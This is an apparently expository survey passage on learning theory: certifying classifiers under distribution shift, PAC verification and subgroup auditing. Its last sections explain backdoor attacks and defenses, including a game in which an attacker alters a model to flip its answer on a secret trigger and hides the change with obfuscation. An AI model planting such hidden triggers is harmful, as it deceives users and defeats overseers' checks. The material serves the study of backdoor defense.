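Moments can also certify rules that are far from constant. If all moments up to order k match, every polynomial of degree k with moderate coefficients has nearly the same average on the training and test inputs. A classifier is usually not a low-degree polynomial, but it may lie between two of them. Polynomials p_down and p_up sandwich a function f if

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

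and the average gap between them on the training distribution is small. The gap is itself a polynomial, so matching moments guarantee that it is small on the test distribution too.

A decision tree with 1,000 leaves asks about one input bit at a time until it reaches a labelled leaf. The training inputs are uniformly random strings of −1s and 1s. If we cut off every path after 20 questions, we get a polynomial of degree at most 20, whatever labels we put at the cuts. Labelling the cuts −1 gives p_down, and labelling them 1 gives p_up. There are at most 1,000 cuts, and a random input reaches each with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the two polynomials differ on at most 0.1% of training inputs. They differ by 2 on those inputs, so their mean squared gap is at most 0.0038, and its square root, r, is at most about 0.062.

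The learner fits a polynomial p of degree 20 to the training labels by least squares and outputs its sign. It never has to find p_down or p_up. The proof uses the root-mean-square distance between functions and ignores sampling error:

1. On the training inputs, p is within r of f, because p_down is within r and p fits at least as well. So p is within 2r of p_down.
2. The square of p − p_down is a polynomial of degree at most 40. If moments up to order 40 match, p is within about 2r of p_down on the test inputs as well.
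3. The gap between p_down and p_up also carries over, so p_down is within about r of f on the test inputs, and p is within 3r of f.
4. Where the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1. The test error is therefore at most (3r)², or about 3.4%.

With 100 input bits, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁸ products of up to 40 bits, far too many to check. For a tree of depth at most three, products of up to 6 bits are enough, and there are about 1.3 billion of those.

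### Running times

Several algorithms assume that the correct labelling is an intersection of k halfspaces, which outputs 1 only if all k halfspaces do. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms for balanced intersections, in which each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training examples.

| Class | Training inputs | Labels may be noisy | Running time |
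|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with boundary through the origin | Gaussian | yes | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | no | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | yes | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | yes | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) |
| Balanced intersections of k halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian | no | (dk/ε)^O(k) + d(k/ε)^O(k²) |
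| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | yes | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

For small k, the running time for balanced intersections nearly matches the best known time for ordinary learning without noise. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) applies the sandwiching approach to geometric rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space.

All these algorithms assume that the training inputs follow a known distribution, but hospital scans are neither Gaussian nor uniformly random bits. Klivans and colleagues point out that a learner could test this assumption too, but it would then reject most real data.

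### When no rule in the class is perfect

With noisy labels, the guarantee depends on the discrepancy bound's λ, which is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the class achieves.

The guarantee must depend on λ to some extent. If two hospitals have the same distribution of scans but opposite labels, completeness still requires the learner to accept, and the guarantee holds only because λ is 1. A milder version of this problem could occur if two hospitals labelled borderline cases of edema by different conventions, and no comparison of their scans would reveal the difference.

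The moment-based algorithm guarantees a test error of at most 32λ + ε. If λ is 2%, this bound is 64% + ε, which is useless. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) reduced the bound to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. Since opt is never larger than λ, the new bound is at most 4% + ε in the same case.

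Their test starts from a fixed classifier h with outputs −1 and 1. It compares the averages of h(x) multiplied by products of input variables, known as Chow parameters, on the training and test inputs. For any rule f in the class,

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] = (1 − average of h(x)f(x))/2.

At every input, h(x)f(x) is at least h(x)p_down(x) minus the gap p_up(x) − p_down(x). If the Chow parameters and ordinary moments match between the training and test distributions, the averages of both terms match too, so h cannot disagree with f much more often on the test inputs than on the training inputs. In the decision-tree example, matching up to order 20 is enough to limit the increase to at most 0.2 percentage points.

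A verifier can also use the Chow test to check someone else's model directly, by running the model on the two sets of inputs. The definition of TDS learning covers only the classifier that the learner itself outputs, though a verifier could use that classifier as a trusted reference for the other model. The model being checked can be arbitrarily complicated, but the correct labelling must be close to a rule in the simple class. Whether a scan shows edema is unlikely to depend on something as simple as one weighted sum of its pixels.

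Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removed opt from the bound by changing what the learner tries to achieve. For a classifier h and a class F, he defines the shift multiaccuracy error as

the largest value of Pr_test[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Pr_train[y ≠ f(x)] over all f in F,

where y is the training label. This needs no test labels. If it is at most ε, then h disagrees with the rule that achieves λ, on the test inputs, at most ε more often than that rule errs in training. Adding that rule's own test error shows that h has a test error of at most λ + ε, or 2% + ε in the example. To achieve this, the learner may have to output a classifier that makes some of its choices at random.

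### Accepting harmless shifts

Completeness only requires a TDS learner to accept when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, so the learner may reject a test set because of a trivial difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues designed learners that are guaranteed to accept a much wider range of distributions, including ones with several peaks or heavy tails.

For balanced intersections of halfspaces, their check resembles the one for the interval on the line. They prove that two such intersections that agree on nearly all Gaussian inputs can differ only near the boundary of either one or far from the origin. The learner therefore counts the test inputs in those two regions. Counting takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, although training takes time exponential in k⁵/ε. A developer with a large computer could therefore train the model, and a hospital could run the check.

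### Lower bounds

For some classes, TDS learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. A function of d bits is monotone if changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. On uniformly random bits, ordinary learners for monotone functions run in about 2^√d time, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. Klivans and colleagues prove that, for large d and an error of at most 10%, a TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training samples or at least that many test samples. With 10,000 bits, that is 2⁴⁰⁰ samples, while ordinary learning takes about 2¹⁰⁰ time. The same lower bound applies to convex sets with Gaussian training inputs.

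Other lower bounds apply to the computing time of statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm can request the average of any bounded function over the distribution and receives an answer correct to within a stated tolerance, but it never sees individual samples. Many common methods can work this way, including gradient descent and comparing moments.

One of these bounds uses the hidden boundary from the earlier example. In the paper on intersections, Klivans and colleagues consider a learner whose training examples are all labelled −1. The learner must accept Gaussian test inputs, but it cannot both accept and output −1 everywhere if more than a fraction ε of the test inputs lie beyond the hidden boundary. Anyone with such a learner could therefore detect an excess of inputs in an unknown direction. This is hard for statistical-query algorithms when the distribution's low-order moments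 match those of a Gaussian. The resulting lower bound, about d^(log(1/ε)), nearly matches the running time of the algorithm for general halfspaces. The proof covers very small errors, about 1/d⁴.

If both labels are common in training, the bound no longer applies to a single halfspace, but it still applies to an intersection of two. One halfspace can split the training inputs evenly while the boundary of the other lies so far out that the training data almost never include an input beyond it. An ordinary learner can ignore the second halfspace, but a test distribution might put many inputs beyond its boundary.

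With noisy labels and no shift, the error bound of λ + opt + ε becomes 3·opt + ε. Known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply only to learners that reach opt + ε, so they did not carry over to TDS learning. Stavropoulos's stricter condition makes TDS learning at least as hard as ordinary learning with noise. Under this condition, statistical-query algorithms for halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs take time d^Ω(1/ε). The best known algorithm takes d^Õ(1/ε²), so at ε = 0.1 the exponents are about 10 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

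### Small neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to networks that predict numbers. It measures error as the root mean squared difference between prediction and label, and guarantees an error of at most λ + opt + ε.

The running times below apply when the training inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, the labels have size at most M, and the network's weights are bounded by constants. The network's depth t is one more than its number of hidden layers. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does.

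| Network | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Sigmoid network of depth t | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O((log(1/ε))^(t−1)) |
| Network of depth t with k units in its first hidden layer and any 1-Lipschitz activations | polynomial in d and M, times 2^Õ(k^1.5·2^(t−1)/ε) |

These running times match the best known for ordinary learning on bounded inputs. The certificate also requires the training inputs to be hypercontractive, which roughly means that rare inputs do not dominate the averages of polynomials. Without this assumption, the learner might reject even when there is no shift. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also cover unbounded training inputs if extreme values are rare enough, but the algorithms are much slower.

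These learners make no assumptions about the test inputs, but they need a bound on the size of the test labels. Without one, a rare input with a very large label could dominate the squared error, and no unlabelled sample would reveal it.

The proof uses one polynomial that is close to the network at every point within some distance of the origin, instead of sandwiching the network between polynomials. The polynomial is close no matter how often each point occurs, so the approximation holds for any test distribution within that distance. If the training inputs are unbounded, the learner uses moments to check that the test distribution puts little weight beyond that distance.

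The algorithms for bounded inputs save time by using kernels, formulas that compare two inputs without listing all the products of their variables. For example, (1 + x·z)⁶ equals a weighted sum over every product of up to six variables. With 100 variables there are 1.7 billion such products, but computing the formula takes about 100 multiplications.

Even so, the networks must be small. With 1-Lipschitz activations, one hidden layer of ten units and ε = 0.1, the exponent in the last row of the table is about 630, ignoring constants and logarithms. Deployed networks have far more units and layers. The guarantee is also informative only if one of these small networks predicts the labels well on both distributions.

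### Rejecting single inputs

A TDS learner may reject all of a hospital's scans because one of its machines produces unfamiliar images. In 2020, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser proposed PQ learning, in which the learner can abstain on individual inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, define it as follows. The learner outputs a classifier h and a selector g, where g(x) is 1 if the learner is willing to classify x and 0 if it abstains. With f as the correct labelling, they must satisfy

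Pr_test[h(x) ≠ f(x) and g(x) = 1] ≤ ε and Pr_train[g(x) = 0] ≤ ε.

Nothing limits how many test inputs the selector rejects. If it rejects 90% of them and ε is 1%, the classifier may be wrong on 10% of those it accepts.

A PQ learner can serve as a TDS learner by rejecting the whole test set when its selector abstains too often. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this approach to build a tolerant learner, which must also accept when the shift is small. The learner fits a classifier by polynomial regression, builds a selector for it, and accepts or rejects the test set based on the share of inputs on which the selector abstains.

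Going from TDS to PQ learning is harder, but Klivans and colleagues prove that it is possible if the TDS learner works for every training distribution. Suppose the learner takes a set of 1,000 inputs, and accepts sets drawn from the training distribution at least one percentage point more often than sets drawn from the test distribution. If we replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time, the acceptance rate must fall by at least 0.001 percentage points at some step. The learner's decision at that step is therefore weak evidence about whether a single input came from training or test, much as one step in the chain of programs in the spoofing proof revealed a bit of a signature.

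The reduction combines many such weak detectors to divide the inputs into regions. The selector abstains in regions where nearly all inputs come from the test distribution. Any label is acceptable in regions where nearly all inputs come from the training distribution, because few test inputs fall there. In the remaining regions, the TDS learner accepts and its classifier labels the inputs.

This equivalence shows that TDS learning of halfspaces is hard without assumptions about the training inputs. An efficient algorithm would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning formulas that are ORs of ANDs. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm does not avoid this difficulty, because it relies on a subroutine to find the best-fitting function in the class, a problem that is NP-hard even for simple classes.

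Klivans and colleagues avoid the hardness for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses, before it sees the test set. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and the boundary passes through the origin. The learner uses the requested labels to estimate the unit vector of weights to within 0.1, so the error in the weighted sum is at most 0.1 for any input. The selector accepts inputs whose estimated sum is at least 0.2 from zero, because the sign of that sum must be correct. The algorithm then transforms the remaining training inputs so that a good share of them lie further from the boundary, and repeats the process until few are left. The algorithm needs no assumptions about the training or test distribution, but someone must be able to label whichever inputs it chooses.

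## Whether checking a model is cheaper than learning it

A TDS learner certifies a classifier it trained itself. A hospital that buys a classifier would rather check the seller's work, using less data and computation than training took. Whether it can depends on what the seller claims.

If the seller claims that the classifier's error is 5%, the hospital can check this to within one percentage point using the 18,445 fresh labelled scans from the first section. The seller might also claim that no other model of the same kind would do much better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) that an error of 15% could be excellent for one hypothesis class and poor for another. To check the second claim, the hospital needs to know opt, the lowest error of any function in the class. The obvious way to find opt is to learn a function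 whose error is within ε of it, which takes on the order of d/ε² labelled examples for a class of VC dimension d.

The two claims are nearly the same if the hospital already knows that some function in the class makes no errors. Any model with error below ε is then within ε of the best, and checking it takes about 1/ε² examples. Learning takes at least about d/ε examples. For ε = 1% and d = 1 million, checking takes about 10,000 examples and learning at least about 100 million, ignoring constants. The difficult case is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about opt.

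### Proofs about a whole class

Goldwasser and colleagues call their version of the problem PAC verification. A prover, such as a company that trains models, exchanges messages with a verifier. Both know the hypothesis class, and each has its own examples from the same distribution D and makes its own private random choices. At the end the verifier either rejects or outputs a hypothesis. Two conditions must hold for every D:

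- Completeness: if the prover follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier outputs a hypothesis with error at most opt + ε.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier outputs a hypothesis with error above opt + ε with probability at most δ.

The verifier and the honest prover must both be efficient. Since the verifier could ignore the prover and learn on its own, a protocol is useful only if the verifier needs fewer examples than a learner would, or examples that are easier to obtain.

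With threshold rules, for example, a prover can give evidence about every function in the class at once. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each rule outputs 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it. Suppose the prover states that 10% of examples have an input below 0.4 and the label 1, and that another 10% have an input above 0.6 and the label 0. If both figures are right, every rule has an error of at least 10%, because a rule with a cutoff below 0.4 gets the whole second group wrong and any other rule gets the whole first group wrong. The verifier can check the two percentages on a few thousand examples of its own.

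Goldwasser and colleagues call this a certificate of loss, and it can be too low by a factor of two. If 10% of examples have label 1 and lie below some point c, and 10% have label 0 and lie above it, a cutoff at c has an error of 20%, but the certificate only rules out errors below 10%. The same factor appears in their theorem for functions made of d thresholds side by side, where the verifier needs about √d examples and guarantees an error of at most 2·opt + ε. Learning to that weaker standard still takes about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

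### A protocol for unions of intervals

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two for a broader class, the functions that output 1 on a union of d intervals between 0 and 1. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The prover uses its examples to divide the range from 0 to 1 into k = 12d/ε cells with equal numbers of examples. It sends the verifier the cells and a table with the share of all examples that fall in each cell with each label.
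2. The verifier rejects unless the two shares for every cell add up to 1/k.
3. The verifier notes the cell and label of each of its own examples and runs an identity test, which checks whether samples come from a fully described distribution. The test rejects, with high probability, if the table's total variation distance from the truth is more than ε/6.
4. If the test passes, the verifier computes the union of d intervals with the lowest error on the table and outputs it.

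With d = 100 and ε = 12%, there are 10,000 cells. A union of 100 intervals has at most 200 endpoints, so its output is constant on all but at most 200 cells. Those cells contain at most 2% of examples according to the table, and at most 4% in reality if the table is within 2% of the truth. They can therefore make a union's error on the table differ from its true error by up to 4 percentage points, and the table's inaccuracy can add another 2, for a total of 6. The union with the lowest error on the table is then at most 12 points worse than the best union.

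Ignoring constants and the dependence on δ, the verifier needs √d/ε^2.5 examples, or about 2,000 here, while a learner needs about 7,000. The honest prover needs about d²/ε⁴, or 48 million, because the identity test is guaranteed to accept only if the table is within about 0.014% of the truth. The protocol would suit a seller with far more data than its customers, but it increases the total data that must be collected.

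### Why the saving is at most quadratic

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that no class allows a much larger saving. The proof uses d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one case, the label is a new coin flip each time an input appears, so every function has an error of 50%. In the other, each input has a favoured label, chosen at random in advance, which appears with probability (1 + b)/2, so some function in the class has an error of (1 − b)/2.

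The labels a verifier receives look random in both worlds if no input repeats. If an input appears twice, its two labels agree with probability 1/2 in the first world and (1 + b²)/2 in the second. Detecting this difference takes about 1/b⁴ repeated inputs. Since m examples contain about m²/(2d) pairs with the same input, telling the worlds apart takes on the order of √d/b² examples.

We can use any PAC verifier to tell the two worlds apart by simulating an honest prover from the first world and running the verifier on the real examples. In the first world, the verifier normally accepts and outputs a function with an error of 50%. In the second, soundness requires it to reject or to output a function with a clearly lower error, and a few more examples show which has happened. With b proportional to ε, the verifier therefore needs on the order of √d/ε² examples, even if the prover has unlimited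 computing power and knows D completely. The explicit bound is (0.005√d − 3)/ε², which is positive only for VC dimensions above 360,000.

For some classes, a verifier needs about as many examples as a learner, even with the prover's help. Goldwasser and colleagues take about d² inputs and a random collection of functions that each label half of the inputs 0 and half 1. Suppose the correct label is always 1 but some inputs are more common than others. The best function in the collection is the one that labels the least common inputs 0, and identifying a nearly optimal one takes on the order of d examples. The proof requires the verifier to output a function from the class. Otherwise, the verifier could output 1 everywhere and make no errors in this example.

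### Comparing distributions with a limited set of tests

The identity test in the interval protocol checks a table with a limited number of cells. On richer inputs, testing for every possible difference is too expensive. For strings of 100 bits, checking whether a distribution is uniform takes about 2⁵⁰ samples, or 10¹⁵. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, look only for differences that some function in a class F can detect. They define the fooling distance between P and Q as

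dist_F(P,Q) = the largest value of |average of f under P − average of f under Q| over all f in F,

where each f outputs 0 or 1. If F has VC dimension d, about d/ε² samples are always enough to test whether this distance is zero or above ε, and for some classes far fewer are.

Such a test gives a verification protocol. The prover sends a complete description D′ of the distribution and a hypothesis h. The verifier tests whether the real distribution D matches D′, using the functions that record whether each hypothesis errs on an example. If it does, every hypothesis has nearly the same error under D and D′, so the verifier can use D′ to work out whether h is nearly the best, without further samples.

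For unions of k intervals, this reduces the number of examples the verifier needs to about √k/ε², which matches the lower bound. In the example with 100 intervals, the verifier needs about 700 examples instead of 2,000. For unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions, it needs about k^(6/7)·(log k)ⁿ examples for fixed ε, while learning needs about k. In two dimensions, verification therefore needs fewer examples than learning only when k exceeds about 10²⁴, if we ignore constants and use natural logarithms.

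Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover starts with a complete description of D, which nobody has for hospital scans. They suspect that efficient provers working from samples could run the protocols for intervals and rectangles, but they do not construct such provers.

They also prove a partial converse, for protocols that are sound for every distribution but need to accept an honest prover only when the inputs follow a stated distribution. Such a protocol can be turned into an identity test, so lower bounds for identity testing also apply to the protocol. The resulting bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on m inputs from the stated distribution. If this complexity is still above 4ε at a large enough m, the verifier needs on the order of √m examples. Unlike a bound based on VC dimension, this bound is lower when the class fits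 random labels poorly on inputs from the stated distribution.

### When the prover can choose inputs

A prover may have a better kind of data rather than more data. If we write outputs as −1 and 1, a function's Fourier coefficient for a set of input bits measures how closely the function follows their parity (whether they contain an even or odd number of ones). A coefficient of 0.2 means that the function and the parity agree on 60% of inputs. If a function has only a few large coefficients, anyone who knows which ones they are can estimate them from random examples and rebuild the function.

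These sets are difficult to find because 100 bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds them efficiently if it can choose inputs and obtain their labels. If parities are hard to learn from noisy data, as cryptographers commonly assume, then finding the sets from random examples alone is also hard.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, only the prover can obtain labels for chosen inputs. If the prover just sent a list of large coefficients, the verifier could check each one but would not notice if any were missing. The verifier therefore runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm itself and asks the prover for the labels. It arranges the requests so that some, at random positions, are for examples whose labels it already has, and the prover cannot tell which. If the prover lied about 5% of requests, the verifier would catch it with 99.4% probability using 100 of these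 hidden examples.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, reduced the number of examples the verifier needs so that it no longer depends on n, the number of input bits. They also gave a protocol for functions that depend on only k of the bits. A learner for these functions uses up to about k·2ᵏ·log(n)/ε² examples, and the verifier uses 2ᵏ times a polynomial in k/ε. The verifier saves a factor of log n, but this is only about 14 for a million bits, so the polynomial could easily outweigh the saving.

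A third protocol covers shallow circuits with AND, OR, NOT and parity gates. Nobody knows how to learn these efficiently from random examples, even when some circuit fits the examples perfectly. The verifier's running time is somewhat more than polynomial, and its error can exceed opt by a factor that grows with log n. All three protocols assume uniformly random input bits.

Gur and colleagues found that the problem becomes almost trivial if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier then needs only about 1/ε labelled examples for any function class that polynomial-size circuits can compute, under any input distribution. The prover searches for the best-fitting function, and known protocols let an efficient verifier check that search. The √d bound does not apply because they assume that each input always has the same label.

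| Class | Examples for learning | Examples for the verifier | Honest prover's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| d thresholds side by side, error up to 2·opt + ε | d | √d | random examples |
| Unions of d intervals | d/ε² | √d/ε^2.5 | random examples |
| Unions of d intervals | d/ε² | √d/ε² | full description of D |
| Functions of k out of n uniform bits | k·2ᵏ·log(n)/ε² | 2ᵏ·poly(k/ε) | random examples |
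| Random balanced functions, output from the class | d | d | any |

The table leaves out constants, most logarithms and, in the first and last rows, the dependence on ε.

### Comparing a model with an algorithm

Developers of neural networks can seldom claim that their model is nearly the best in its class, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Mutreja and Shafer therefore propose requiring instead that the verifier's output have a loss at most ε above the expected loss of a stated algorithm. They give a protocol for statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through queries for averages over the distribution. If each batch of queries divides the inputs into at most s groups, the verifier needs about √s samples, while running the algorithm can take about s.

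They also describe a case with a much larger gap, in which an analyst asks a million yes-or-no questions about a distribution and each question can depend on the earlier answers. Because of this dependence, the known methods for answering all the questions from one sample need a sample that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and so does any method if there are enough possible inputs. Once the questions are fixed, however, about 87,500 fresh examples are enough to check all million answers to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. That is less than five times as many as are needed to check one answer.

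### Finding a subgroup on which a model does badly

A classifier with an overall error of 5% may do much worse on some group of patients. If someone names the group, a modest number of labelled scans from it is enough to check. Searching for such a group within a large class, such as all groups defined by a weighted sum of age, weight and other measurements, can be as hard as learning.

Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu proved in 2018 that this search is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner has to find a rule that predicts the labels slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in the class beats guessing by a stated margin. Their theorem concerns groups with unusual rates of positive answers or false positives, but the same reduction works for groups with unusual error rates.

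To turn an audit into a learning problem, we label each scan 1 if the model is wrong on it and 0 if the model is right, then reweight the scans so that each label has half the total weight. Suppose the model's overall error rate is 5%, but its error rate is 20% in a group that makes up 10% of patients. That group contains 40% of the model's mistakes and 8.4% of its correct answers. A rule that predicts a mistake for everyone in the group and nobody else has an error of (60% + 8.4%)/2 = 34.2%, well below the 50% error of guessing. A weak agnostic learner will therefore find some rule that beats guessing. Any such rule picks out a group with a larger share of the mistakes than of the correct answers, so the model's error rate there is above average.

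Conversely, we can use an efficient auditor as an efficient weak learner. For any data in which the labels 0 and 1 are equally common, we give the auditor a model that always outputs 0, which is wrong exactly where the label is 1. If the auditor finds a group of 10% of inputs on which this model is wrong 80% of the time, the rule "1 inside the group, 0 outside" has an error of 44%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

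Auditing is therefore hard in the worst case, even for simple groups. Bun and colleagues cite results showing that agnostic learning is intractable for halfspaces when the input distribution is arbitrary. The obstacle is computing time, since about d/ε² examples are enough to compare all the groups in a class of VC dimension d. Ordinary learning methods may still find many bad subgroups in practice, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

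PAC verification can supply that proof for some classes. After the relabelling, "no group in this class does much worse than average" means opt is close to 50%. If the groups are unions of age ranges, the interval protocol applies. The verifier measures the error of the rule it outputs, and if that error is at least 49%, opt is at least 49% − ε.

### Testing whether any function fits

A property tester only has to decide whether some function in a class fits the data, not find that function. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron introduced this problem for learning in 1998. Their tester must distinguish a class that contains a perfect function from one in which every function has an error of at least ε. Kearns and Ron showed in 2000 that this can take far fewer examples than learning if the tester may compare the data with a somewhat larger class.

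For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we want to test whether a fixed labelling is a union of a million intervals. We split the range into 100 million equal cells and draw 200,000 labelled examples, so about 200 pairs of examples share a cell. A union of a million intervals has endpoints in at most 2% of the cells, and only in those cells can a pair have different labels, so we expect at most about two pairs to differ. If the labelling differs on at least 10% of inputs from every function that is constant on each cell, we expect at least 20 pairs to differ. Learning the class would take millions of examples, because its VC dimension is 2 million. But the test gives no guarantee for labellings between these two cases, such as a union of 20 million intervals.

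A tolerant tester distinguishes two nonzero values of opt, so running one repeatedly gives an estimate of opt. Gur and colleagues show that this estimate is enough for PAC verification, because the verifier can compare it with the measured error of the prover's model. Their protocol for functions of k bits works this way. However, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that tolerant testing for d thresholds side by side takes about d examples, ignoring logarithms, so the protocol that uses √d examples depends on the prover's help.

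### The verifier's own examples

All these protocols require the verifier to have labelled examples from D that the prover did not supply and cannot see. The training set usually doesn't qualify, because the developer knows it. In the Fourier protocol, a dishonest prover that recognised the hidden examples could label them correctly and lie about everything else. In the interval protocol, 2,000 examples leave at least 8,000 of the 10,000 cells empty, and a prover that knew which cells were empty could adjust the table to pass the test. A hospital could keep some of its labelled scans from the developer, but the guarantee would then cover only the distribution of those scans. A proof of training could not replace the hidden examples because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it cannot detect skewed data.

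A prover could help a verifier that has no fresh inputs if the verifier could check that the inputs it received were genuine and random. The signed inputs in the strong spoofing theorem would allow this if the prover held the private key. The verifier could choose each input's random string and ask the prover for the signatures. Because each signature is unique, the prover could not favour inputs that the model gets right. A few such inputs would expose a spoofed model. Hospital scans have no such signatures, so a verifier that asks the developer for a new scan cannot tell whether the developer chose an easy one.

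## Judging one input at a time

A doctor looking at one scan needs to know whether to trust a classifier's answer on that scan, not how often the classifier errs. This can be easier to determine than whether the whole model is sound. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models have hidden faults that no efficient inspection can detect. But a fault does harm only when an input triggers it, and by then the verifier has that input as well as the model.

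### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game. An attacker alters a model so that it gives a different answer on one input, the trigger, and a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from a known class.
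2. Chance selects the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. With probability 1/2 the defender receives f and a new random input, and otherwise it receives f* and x*. It should accept f and reject f*.

The defender can read the model's code and run it on random inputs from D, but receives no correct labels. If f is the correct labelling, the defender must decide whether the model is right on this input. If f is sometimes wrong, a correct "accept" shows only that the attacker has not changed the answer.

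### Why the trigger must be random

Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of them. The trigger is almost certainly an input where f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there. A defender that rejects whenever the output is 1 loses about one game in a million.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it would pick the one input where f outputs 1 and move the 1 to another random input. The defender would then receive a function that outputs 1 on one random input, and a separate input on which it outputs 0. An unaltered function would look almost exactly the same, so the defender could only guess. The attacker could also do this with a random trigger if it saw the trigger before choosing f, so the game requires it to choose f first.

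### Predicting the answer and taking a vote

If the defender has unlimited computing time, its chances of winning depend on the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or one half if that is larger, because guessing always wins half the time. As the inputs get longer, the best defender's probability of winning therefore tends to 1 exactly when dε tends to 0, written ε = o(1/d).

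The upper limit comes from classes that contain every possible labelling of the inputs, like the one in the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely images. If f is a random labelling and the attacker flips the label of one image, f* also looks like a random labelling. The change affects only 0.1% of inputs, but no defender can do better than guessing.

To reach the lower limit, the defender tries to predict what f would output on the input it has received. It runs the model on a sample of random inputs, gives the results to a learning algorithm, and uses what the algorithm learns to make the prediction. It repeats this with new samples and rejects if most of the predictions differ from the model's answer.

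For example, let d be 10 and ε one in a million. Each round uses 200,000 random inputs, so the chance that they include an altered input is at most 20%. If they include none, the learning algorithm sees only answers that f would also give, and its prediction for a random input is wrong with probability at most 0.005%. Voting corrects for the rounds that do include an altered input, because each round has a new sample. It may not help with an input that is hard to predict in every round, but a random trigger is seldom such an input. With enough rounds, the defender wins at least 99.985% of games. For a class with a VC dimension of a million, the same guarantee would require the attacker to change at most one answer in 100 billion.

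Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that doesn't relearn the function. The defender draws one function at random from the class, favouring those that seldom disagree with the model it received, and compares that function's answer with the model's. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the researchers hope practical versions will need less computation. One such version could add random noise to the model's existing weights, as in the PAC-Bayes bounds.

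### Limits on computing time

The prediction method behind the theorem takes exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), where n is the number of input bits and p is some fixed polynomial.

Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make its predictions. But some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least if all programs can consult a shared source of random bits. Christiano and colleagues take a class of 2ⁿ random functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f*, and a defender that always accepts will win. The class remains defendable if each function may also have one exception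 written openly in its code, since the defender can check whether the input is that exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that functions which only look random, and which ordinary programs can compute, would also form a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

Polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (the tool from the spoofing proof) exist. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random, so the defender cannot predict the correct output at the trigger, and obfuscation hides the attacker's change. With 100-bit inputs, the altered circuit can differ from the original on a single input out of about 10³⁰, yet no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because dε is tiny.

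### Checking one path through a decision tree

For decision trees, detection can take much less computation than learning. Suppose each input is 20 uniformly random bits, trees may have at most 16 leaves, and the attacker may change the tree's output on fewer than one in 25,600 inputs. The original tree reads only the first bit and outputs it.

The attacker can change the answer on the trigger by adding questions about other bits, so that only inputs matching the trigger on all of those bits reach the altered leaf. Each added question halves the share of inputs reaching that leaf and adds one leaf to the tree. After 14 extra questions, the tree has 16 leaves and the altered leaf receives one input in 32,768. With 13, it would receive one in 16,384, which is too large a share.

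The detector follows its input's path through the tree and rejects the input if that path tests eight or more different bits. The trigger's path tests 15, while every path in the original tree tests one.

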